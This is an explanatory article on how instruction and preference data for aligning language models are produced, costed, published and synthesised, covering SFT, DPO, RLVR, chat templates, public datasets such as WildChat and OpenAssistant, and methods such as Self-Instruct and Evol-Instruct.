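# Synthetic instruction data from aligned models and the openness of alignment datasets

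## What instruction and preference data are

Alignment data consists of the requests, answers and judgements that developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers rarely publish this data, even when they give the finished model away, and paying people to write a replacement is expensive. Researchers therefore often have an existing assistant write one, and they call the result synthetic data. To understand how good synthetic data is, and how much it repeats the assistant's own training data, readers first need to know what the original data looks like and how training uses it.

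The question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "The capital of France is Paris." make a complete item of instruction data. The pair is useful mainly for its form, since the fact itself already appears throughout the text that language models train on. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training chat models, a base model (one trained only to predict text) might continue the pattern with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. From many question-and-answer pairs, a model learns to follow a question with an answer.

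Preference data adds a rejected answer to each request and chosen answer. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the request is for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says the colour comes from light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, either a person or another model, picks A. The rejected answer provides information that a good answer alone cannot, because it shows a worse response that a model might well have written.

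Lambert warns in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer in a pair is often better than the rejected one without being correct, and that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both answers are wrong. The format is popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Annotators may mark their choice on a scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

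Some preference pairs need no annotator. For a mathematics problem, the chosen answer can be one with the right result and the rejected answer one with a wrong result. Lambert's other example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the rule about the letter and once without it, then records both poems as answers to the full request. The poem written without the rule becomes the rejected answer.

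### How a model produces text

Both kinds of training change the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Apertus 1.0, a Swiss public-sector model, has 131,072 entries (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, typically by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end, or until the text reaches the maximum length the model can handle.

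A request and its answer form one continuous sequence of tokens, and the model applies the same computation at every position to predict the next token. This procedure doesn't require the model to plan an answer separately before writing it.

### From base model to aligned model

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer joins a request and its answer into one sequence and, at each position in the answer, looks up the probability that the model gives to the token that really does come next. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, as

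$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \, \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ in a sequence of $n$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the token belongs to the answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is the negative logarithm of their product, 0.36, or about 1.02. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over the whole dataset. Apart from $m_i$, this is the same loss that developers use to train the base model.

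That factor, the mask, removes the user's tokens from the sum, so the model reads the request as context but isn't trained to predict it. In Lambert's words, the model learns "how to respond, not how to ask". For a conversation with several turns, a developer can include every assistant reply in the sum or only the last. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a Polish language model, describes also masking the control tokens that separate the turns.

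Some researchers have questioned the convention of masking. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the request in the loss and leaves out only the format's fixed tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) replaces the choice between a weight of one and zero with adjustable weights, so the user's tokens can count partially. Developers who publish only their model's weights need not say which approach they chose, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a given model was ever trained directly to write requests.

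SFT pushes the model towards one particular answer, token by token. Preference training, the second stage, compares whole answers. The RLHF Book stresses that this stage also gives the model examples of what to avoid. There are two common methods of preference training.

The older way goes through a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number for quality. Developers usually build one from a language model that has already gone through SFT, adding a final layer that outputs the score. They then train it on preference pairs, under the assumption that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

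$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotator's choice. Adding the same constant to every score would not change these probabilities, so a score means little on its own.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to score the language model's answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training pairs. Developers still use this method when quality can't be tested mechanically. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses for this stage a reward model that anyone can download. A reward model can also annotate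 data by scoring several answers to one request, and the best and worst answers then form a new preference pair.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs but trains no separate reward model. The method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), keeps a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT, as a reference. For each pair, it measures how much more or less probable the chosen and rejected answers have each become compared with the reference. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

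The justification is algebraic. For any reward, an exact formula gives the model that maximizes the reward minus the penalty for drift. Rearranging this formula gives the reward of an answer as the sum of two terms. The first is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the answer and the reference model's, multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The second involves a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute. But it depends only on the request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, and the preference formula uses only these differences.

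The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two answers, which doesn't require the preferred answer's probability to rise. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability has to go elsewhere, possibly to text that appears in neither answer. It is unclear how much harm this does.

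The third stage trains on whether answers are correct instead of on judgements of their quality. *Tulu 3* (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The data needs no model answers, only requests and a way to check the responses, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites the advantage that, when every request has such a check, there is no reward model whose errors could swamp the training signal. The method has spread well beyond mathematics. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists software engineering, web search and office work among its training environments, along with chat and safety, where it is less obvious what a correct answer would be.

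The amount of data differs a good deal between stages. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RLVR for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The order of the stages can also vary, and Apertus 1.5 goes through RLVR before DPO.

### The chat template

A request and its answer form one string of tokens, so a chat template marks where the user stops and the assistant starts. The template is a fixed pattern of special tokens that the developer wraps around every message. Datasets normally store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), and software converts the list into the pattern used for a particular model. The system message, if there is one, comes first and gives standing instructions, such as a persona.

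Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, divide the input to an aligned model into three parts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, they look like this, with the answer added as a last row:

| Part | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-query template | A marker that opens a header, the word "user", a marker that closes the header | The developer |
| Query | "What material should I use to build a nest?" | The user |
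| Post-query template | A marker that ends the turn, then a second header with the word "assistant" | The developer |
| Answer | Text up to the next end-of-turn marker | The model |

A chat model replies because of the post-query template. In SFT, the header with the word "assistant" always comes just before an answer, so an answer is by far the most likely text to follow it. Other model families use different markers in much the same structure, and users of ordinary chat services never see the template.

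In the training data, a user's request always follows the pre-query template. An aligned model given only this template therefore tends to write a request of its own, and the Magpie method is based on this observation. Barbero and colleagues add that developers typically introduce the template's special tokens only after the main training on web text. This ties the tokens to alignment data in a way that ordinary words are not.

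### What counts as alignment data, and what counts as open

Researchers use "alignment data" in two senses. The narrow sense covers data that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. Barbero and colleagues use the wide sense, which covers any targeted collection meant to steer a model or improve a specific ability, including mathematics, reasoning and the handling of long documents. They avoid the term "post-training data" because developers increasingly use such data earlier in training. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to OLMo 2, whose midtraining, a stage before SFT, included instruction data and worked reasoning. How a finding should be interpreted depends on which sense is used. A model that reproduces a school algebra problem from its fine-tuning set has repeated alignment data in the wide sense, though few people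 would connect the problem with safety or good conduct.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, and so run it or train it further. It has open data if its developer also publishes what it trained on. Llama-3-Instruct has open weights but private alignment data, as is usual among the strongest downloadable models. Ettinger and colleagues reserve "fully open" for releases that also provide the data and the intermediate versions of the model, and Olmo 3 comes with a separate dataset for each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues, of the Apertus team, call for open weights, data, code, recipes and values, where open values means publishing the principles behind the model's behaviour.

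Someone with only a model's weights can observe its behavior but cannot look up the training examples that produced that behavior. However, running the model themselves lets them control the chat template, which a hosted service normally does not allow. They can end the input anywhere, including where the user's message should begin.

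## Why most alignment data is private or narrow

Public alignment data is scarce in large part because human annotation is expensive. Many organisations cannot afford it, and those that buy it have commercial, contractual and legal reasons to keep it private. Company staff, volunteers and chatbot users have supplied some public data, but none of them are typical of the people who use chat models. Preference data also loses value as models change.

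### The price of human judgement

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, while a strong model can supply one for less than a cent. Developers usually buy human judgements from companies that recruit and manage annotators, such as Scale AI. Lambert puts a small contract, lasting about six weeks, at around $500,000. That would buy 50,000 to 500,000 judgements at $1 to $10 each, some of which the buyer will discard.

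Buyers first have to find a vendor, which Lambert says depends on connections because vendors cannot organise enough qualified people to meet demand. Vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Lambert also describes a recurring pattern in which some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

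The two sides then agree on written instructions for the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prints the full instructions for a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA commissioned, which give an idea of the labour involved. An annotator first checks the request against a long list of reasons to skip it. The annotator then rates each of two answers on five scales and writes 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. Finally, the annotator says which answer is better and by how much, with another short explanation. The annotator may use a search engine to check facts, but not a chatbot.

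Scheduling is another constraint. Vendors book specialists in mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so buyers often can't easily postpone data collection, even when they realise that waiting would be better. Buyers also need a working training pipeline before the first delivery, because the vendor relies on feedback from training to correct the annotators' work.

The data arrives in weekly batches. The buyer uses the first weeks to look for misunderstandings and narrow the task, and Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model. But a team doing this for the first time may see no gain on its tests and still have to accept the remaining batches, in which annotators compare answers from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on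 preference data that no final model used.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second generation of chat models, shows how much human annotation a large laboratory collected. Annotators wrote both the request and the answer for 27,540 instruction examples, and made 1,418,091 comparisons between pairs of answers. At Lambert's 2026 prices, the comparisons alone would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

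Meta could have bought many more written answers, but its researchers decided they had enough. The model had improved when they set aside millions of examples from other organisations' datasets and trained it on a smaller, cleaner set. They then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', which suggested to them that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers. They also found that models performed markedly differently depending on which vendor supplied the data, so buyers cannot assume that the same spending will bring the same improvement.

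Most academic and non-profit groups cannot afford sums like these. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gets most of its funding from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, yet it bought no human preference data for Tülu 3, its 2024 training recipe. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, said in a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, that Ai2 did not have the money and used a language model as the judge instead.

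### Reasons to keep the data private

A company that has spent millions of dollars on annotation has little reason to share the data with its competitors. Lambert writes that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that judgements from models work about as well. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, when they already had some of the strongest models to do the job instead. One possible explanation is Lambert's rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas a model's judgements are consistent but repeat the same biases throughout the data. Outsiders cannot easily test whether the laboratories are right to pay for human judgements, because a proper comparison would need the private data.

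The annotators' instructions are valuable too, since they record in detail what a developer wants its model to do. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people outside a laboratory normally never see them. In 2022, OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, but later deleted them. Lambert recovered the document and hosts a copy.

Some developers may be willing to publish their data but not free to do so. According to Lambert, vendors' default terms often prohibit customers from publishing the data they buy. Vendors have good reason for this, as few customers will pay for data they can download. Some buyers do seem able to negotiate the terms. A team at the software company Hugging Face, which included Lambert, commissioned a dataset called No Robots and made it public, and NVIDIA has published comparisons by annotators from Scale AI.

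Conversations with real users raise privacy problems because people put personal details into them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers published a million conversations, which they gathered by offering the public free access to ChatGPT. Each user first had to accept a data agreement and then confirm, in a second pop-up, that the researchers could publish or share the data. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details in at least ten languages. The researchers also replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes, and Ai2's legal team reviewed each release. Some personal information still remained. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study that uses the dataset, reports that other researchers alerted the WildChat team to further details and that the team took steps to remove them.

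A company that runs a popular chatbot would find this hard to copy, because its users may have agreed to let it train on their conversations without agreeing to let anyone read them. Meta avoided the problem in Llama 2 by leaving its users' data out of the instruction data.

Safety data is also hard to publish because it can contain harmful text. Meta asked some annotators to write requests designed to provoke harmful answers, and then to compare the answers. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of these comparisons, and one was unsafe in another 18%, so publishing the set would release unsafe text in more than half of the pairs, along with the requests that produced it. Zhao and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a model's restrictions. They printed one in full and offered the others only to safety researchers who could justify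 the request. Some developers have published safety data despite this risk. *Llama 2* lists a public set of 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic among its training data.

Publication also makes it easier to bring a legal claim. A copyright owner can search a public dataset for copied text, and an AI company can search it for answers written by its own model, whose reuse its terms may restrict. To reduce the second risk, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's turns in longer conversations with text from other models. They used two models from the French company Mistral only after NVIDIA signed an agreement allowing it to release the models' answers.

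These are good reasons, but they do not justify withholding everything. Privacy is a strong argument against publishing users' conversations, but it applies only weakly to requests that paid annotators made up. A vendor's ban on releasing data need not stop a developer from describing how annotators produced it. The competitive argument is also much weaker once a model is several generations old.

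### How open the most open releases are

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. In a lecture, Lambert makes the weaker claim that "very few" have. In both, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the closest example.

The most recent of these, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains much of what is usually missing. It has 40,476 comparisons under a licence that permits commercial use. Wang and colleagues name the two vendors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated, and break down more than 6,400 annotators by country. They also explain which judgements they removed. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, which ran from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. The researchers dropped a pair if anyone thought neither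 answer was valid. Otherwise they kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even these were more than two points apart.

Readers seem to have everything they need to repeat the collection except the price, which the researchers do not give. Lambert's stricter statement may still hold because it concerns models. NVIDIA trains its own models on a mixture of human and machine feedback, and HelpSteer3's thorough documentation covers only part of that mixture.

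The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to settle how much an AI developer must disclose. Version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition*, from October 2024, requires developers to publish the code and the model's parameters, but not the training data. They must still publish enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information must cover all the data, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. Developers must also list which data is publicly available and which can be obtained from third parties, even for a fee.

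For alignment data, this is a compromise between secrecy and the Olmo 3 team's "fully open" standard, which includes the data itself. A developer whose vendor forbids publication could still meet the definition by describing the annotators, their instructions and the filtering, but few developers do even that. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Lambert said that Meta had shared an outline of its method for the Llama 3.1 models, but not the specifics or the data.

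### Who wrote the public data

Public datasets that contain human writing come mainly from company employees, volunteers and chatbot users. Databricks, a software company, had its employees write Dolly in 2023. Volunteers created OpenAssistant the same year, as *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes. The largest collections are logs of people using chatbots. HelpSteer3 takes its requests from two such collections, ShareGPT and WildChat, and adds paid judgements.

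| Dataset | Who supplied the text | Size | Languages | Main content | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks staff wrote requests and answers | 15,011 pairs | English | Single questions and short writing tasks | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked messages | 161,443 messages | 35 | Conversations with alternative replies | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot users wrote requests, 17 models answered, paid annotators judged | 40,476 comparisons | English and 13 others | General, science, code and multilingual requests | CC BY 4.0 |
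| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users chose conversations to share | About 94,000 conversations | 41 (92% English) | General ChatGPT use | Listed as CC0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to two chatbot websites | 1 million conversations | 65 (78% English) | Conversations with 25 models | Its own agreement |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free ChatGPT service | 1.04 million conversations | 68 (53% English) | Mostly writing help and fiction | Ai2 ImpACT at first, later ODC-BY |

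The sizes and language figures for Dolly and the three chatbot logs come from Zhao and colleagues. They count only 11 languages in OpenAssistant, compared with 35 in the original paper, probably because they ignored languages with few messages. Each licence covers only what its publisher had the right to license. The CC0 label on ShareGPT implies that a person who collects ChatGPT's answers can put them in the public domain, but it doesn't establish that they can.

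Company staff are convenient because their employer can instruct them and own the result. But employees who invent questions for a dataset don't need the answers, and this affects what they write. Every item in Dolly is a single exchange, with no follow-up questions. Its requests average 110 tokens and its answers 91, compared with 296 and 441 in WildChat. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the user messages, it flagged none of Dolly's and 6% of WildChat's. A model trained only on Dolly would have little practice with long, messy or hostile requests.

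Volunteers choose their own tasks. In OpenAssistant, they wrote so many opening requests that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue, while writing a good reply took research and earned extra points on a leaderboard. As a result, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contain only an opening request. The volunteers were also an unusual group. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues recruited the respondents through the project's chat server, so the survey over-represents the most active volunteers, but a small number of heavy contributors did write much of the data. Spanish is the second most common language in the dataset, ahead of Russian and Chinese, largely because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project.

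Unlike either of these methods, chatbot logs provide requests from people who wanted something, but it is hard to know who those people were. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes ShareGPT as a website where users could share their ChatGPT conversations. The same researchers trained Vicuna, an early open chatbot, on these conversations. People presumably shared conversations they found impressive or funny rather than dull or private ones.

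*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a public demonstration of Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the Arena put a request to two models and vote for the better answer, so many come to test models and may ask questions they wouldn't ask at work. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site had collected about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, and 77% of its conversations were in English.

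WildChat's users had other motives. The service was free, needed no account and had looser limits than ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that this drew people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. Some of the figures fit this account. A quarter of the conversations came from Russia and China. Of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, it classed 88.5% as sexual. Just 211 users submitted one jailbreak for erotic fiction 3,903 times, about 18 times each on average.

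In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that 61.9% asked for help with writing, including fiction, and only 6.7% were about code. This doesn't support their warning that the data may contain too many coding questions, which they give because the chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site for software developers.

WildChat's sample is skewed, but it appears to cover much of what the smaller datasets contain. Zhao and colleagues trained the same base model separately on the opening requests of each dataset, then measured how well each version predicted the requests in the others. The WildChat version predicted requests in OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any version except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. Because of the skew, WildChat is still poor evidence of how common each kind of request is among ordinary users, which matters to a developer who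 wants to train for typical use.

Paid specialists reduce some of these problems and add others. For HelpSteer3, science annotators needed a relevant degree and programmers needed work experience. But 57% of the annotators for general requests were in the United States, and 28% were in Britain and Canada. Annotators also skipped unsafe requests and any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. These exclusions are sensible for a company that plans to publish its data, but they remove some of the subjects on which a bad answer does the most harm.

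The choice of vendor may also affect the data. Annotators from Scale AI mostly judged one answer clearly better than the other, while those from Translated, who handled the multilingual requests, rated many more pairs as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues think the companies may train their annotators differently, although the multilingual requests were also older and perhaps easier, which would make the answers harder to tell apart.

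### Why preference data ages

Instruction data stays fairly useful because it doesn't much matter which model or person wrote the answer. Preference data depends more on its source, since each judgement compares two particular answers.

Suppose annotators compare answers from an early version of a model, which often gets facts wrong. A reward model trained on their choices learns to penalise factual errors. Reinforcement learning then removes most of those errors, and the new version's answers differ mainly in tone and length. The reward model was trained on few comparisons between answers that differ only in tone or length, so its scores become unreliable for the differences that remain. DPO has a related problem. If the model would almost never write the rejected answer, making that answer even less likely changes very little.

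Researchers therefore prefer on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term means data from the current version of the model being trained. Lambert uses it more loosely for preference data, to mean comparisons between answers from the same family of models. *Llama 2* describes how Meta used each week's judgements to improve its reward model, which helped to train a better chat model. Annotators then compared answers from the latest chat models before the next round, to keep the reward model accurate. Meta produced five main versions of the chat model this way.

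OpenAssistant may be an example of what happens when people rank answers that did not come from the model being trained. Its volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers. When Kilcher and colleagues used these rankings for reinforcement learning, the results were mixed. One 30-billion-parameter model's rating in head-to-head comparisons rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked the model's own answers, had improved much more consistently. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the source of the ranked answers explains at least part of the gap, though they did not test this.

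For Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues used answers from their own models to repeat the procedure behind UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with a language model as judge. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Lambert said the benefit over ready-made preference data was a low percentage, which the team considered worth the extra work.

Older and borrowed data can also be useful. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that such data is easier to obtain and more diverse, and that it often improves models. Meta used about 1.5 million public comparisons, over two thirds of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, to start training its reward models. It kept this data in the mixture after finding that it did no harm, and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

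HelpSteer3 provides the most striking evidence that data from other models can greatly improve a model. Its annotators compared answers from 17 models, none of them from Meta's Llama family. Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on the English part of the data to improve Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from real users, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. They did not collect matching judgements on Llama's own answers, so it is unclear how much higher the score would have been with on-policy data.

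On this evidence, fresh comparisons are better than old ones, though the margin probably varies with the method and the model. A fixed public dataset cannot include fresh comparisons for a model that appears later. A team that wants them has to generate new answers from its own model and have someone judge them. If it pays people to do the judging, it needs another contract for each new model.

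## Generating data by prompting a model with examples

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers who could not afford human annotators developed ways to generate most of a dataset with a language model. They put a few human-written examples into a prompt and asked the model for more like them. Later methods changed the contents of the prompt, and some also used models to judge answers.

### Self-Instruct

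The method that most of the others build on comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*. They worked with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. It could not follow instructions reliably, but it could continue a numbered list of tasks. The researchers and their labmates wrote a pool of 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. A program then repeated these steps:

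1. Draw eight instructions at random from the pool, six by people and two that the model wrote earlier.
2. List them in a prompt as tasks 1 to 8, under the words "Come up with a series of tasks", and stop after "Task 9:". The model carries on the list, to task 15 at most.
3. Compare each new instruction with every instruction in the pool, and discard it if its similarity to any of them is 0.7 or more.
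4. Prompt the model again, this time with worked examples of other tasks, to write an answer and any input the task needs.
5. Discard faulty results, such as an answer that merely repeats the input, and add the surviving tasks to the pool.

The similarity measure, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a story about the sea" share five of their six words, which gives a score of 0.83, so the filter would reject whichever came second. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only the word "the" with the first instruction and scores 0.17, so it would enter the pool even though the task is much the same.

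In step 4, for tasks with a small set of possible answers, the researchers had GPT-3 list the answers first and then write an input to match each one. When the model wrote the input first, its inputs tended to call for the same answer. For example, when asked for examples of detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences.

The run produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600, or roughly a cent per instruction. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, but only 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% were valid in every part. In one faulty example, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code.

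Training GPT-3 on this data still helped a great deal, despite the errors. Its score on a set of unfamiliar language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples mostly had the right format. They also found that adding more than about 16,000 instructions made little difference to the trained model. But when they kept the instructions and had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, the trained model did 10% better.

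*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 seeds but had that newer InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, write the instructions as well as the answers. It also simplified the procedure, and generating its 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Training LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, on these examples cost less than $100 more.

GPT-3 had written its own training data, whereas Alpaca learned from a stronger model that OpenAI had already aligned, which made it an early example of distillation in chat models. In a blind comparison by the project's five student authors, Alpaca beat its teacher 90 times and lost 89 times. Most of the requests were everyday ones, such as writing emails and social media posts, so the near tie is little evidence that Alpaca knew as much as its teacher. It wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, for example. Taori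 and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors.

### Changing what goes into the prompt

Instructions from Self-Instruct average 16 words, and most are easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduces Evol-Instruct, a method for making such instructions harder. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction using one of six prompts chosen at random. Five of the prompts are for writing a harder version, for instance by adding a constraint, requiring more steps of reasoning or attaching data to work on. "Suggest a soup recipe" might become a request for a soup without dairy that feeds six. The sixth prompt is for writing an entirely new instruction in the same field but on a rarer subject. The prompt for adding a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words each time, to keep the instructions from becoming too complex.

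ChatGPT then answers the new instruction, and a filter checks for signs that the rewriting failed. It rejects an instruction that adds nothing to the old one, or that copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the rewriting prompt. It also rejects any instruction whose answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words. This last rule is meant to remove requests that ChatGPT can't handle, but it presumably also removes short refusals of harmful requests, which a safe model needs to learn from. If a new instruction is rejected, the old one is kept and tried again in the next round. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000.

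All of these datasets consist of single exchanges. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) produced longer conversations in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and one as the assistant. Their dataset, UltraChat, has about 1.5 million conversations. The copy playing the user often started behaving like an assistant when its prompt contained only the conversation so far, so the researchers added instructions to adopt various personalities and, in writing tasks, reminders of what the user wanted. They also removed lines like "Thank you", which made the simulated users implausibly polite.

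UltraChat's creators got some of its opening lines by starting from general topics. ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions per subtopic, then ten more questions based on each of those. This comes to between 99,000 and 165,000 questions, without any human examples. Other opening lines came from the 10,000 things mentioned most often on Wikipedia, and from passages of web text that the user might want to summarise or translate. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) combines topics with Self-Instruct. A base model suggests topics, software removes the duplicates, and the model then writes instructions for a given topic and type of task.

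Another way to vary the prompt is to describe a person. A model asked for a maths problem that a beekeeper might face will write a different one than it would for a nurse. Persona Hub, from the Chinese company Tencent, contains a billion short descriptions of people that its creators derived from web pages. They used the descriptions to generate mathematics and logic problems, instructions, game characters and texts rich in facts, according to *Polypersona* (2025). Most of the collection is not public. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) gives the size of the public release as 200,000 personas, and lists two newer synthetic collections with about a million each. A persona doesn't guarantee realistic requests, because the model still has to guess what such a person would ask. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises synthetic personas as often too shallow to capture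 the variety of real people.

Existing documents provide variety without a model having to generate it. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treated web passages as answers and had a model write an instruction that each one could answer. The model then selected the best pairs for training. This keeps the answers human-written, but it works only for passages that resemble a good answer to an instruction.

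In *AgentInstruct*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft used documents and computer code only as raw material and had models write both the instruction and the response in each pair. Their system passes each document through a series of agents, which are copies of a model such as GPT-4 with different instructions and sometimes tools such as a search engine. One group of agents rewrites the document into a more useful form, another writes questions or tasks about it, and a third makes those tasks harder. The researchers set up a series for each of 17 skills, from creative writing to using software tools, and produced about 25 million pairs.

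### How seeds limit the variety of a dataset

One of Mitra and colleagues' examples starts from a web article about uric acid. One agent turns the article into a short argument that high uric acid may increase the risk of cardiovascular disease. A second agent, assigned to write questions about strengthening arguments, writes one asking which of five statements would best support the claim. A third suggests making the question harder with a wrong option that appears to support the argument but has no bearing on the cause, and a fourth rewrites the options accordingly.

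The agents add much that was not in the article, including the form of an argument, the type of question and the misleading option. But the question is still about uric acid, and a question about contract law would need a different document. The first agent's choice also affects which questions can be written, since a question about strengthening an argument needs a passage that makes one. If that agent had turned the article into a poem, the system would have selected different question writers.

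Self-Instruct's seed tasks constrain the output less, because the prompt is for new tasks rather than tasks about the seeds. The seeds still affect what the model is likely to write. Wang and colleagues note that including programming tasks among them makes the model more likely to produce programming tasks.

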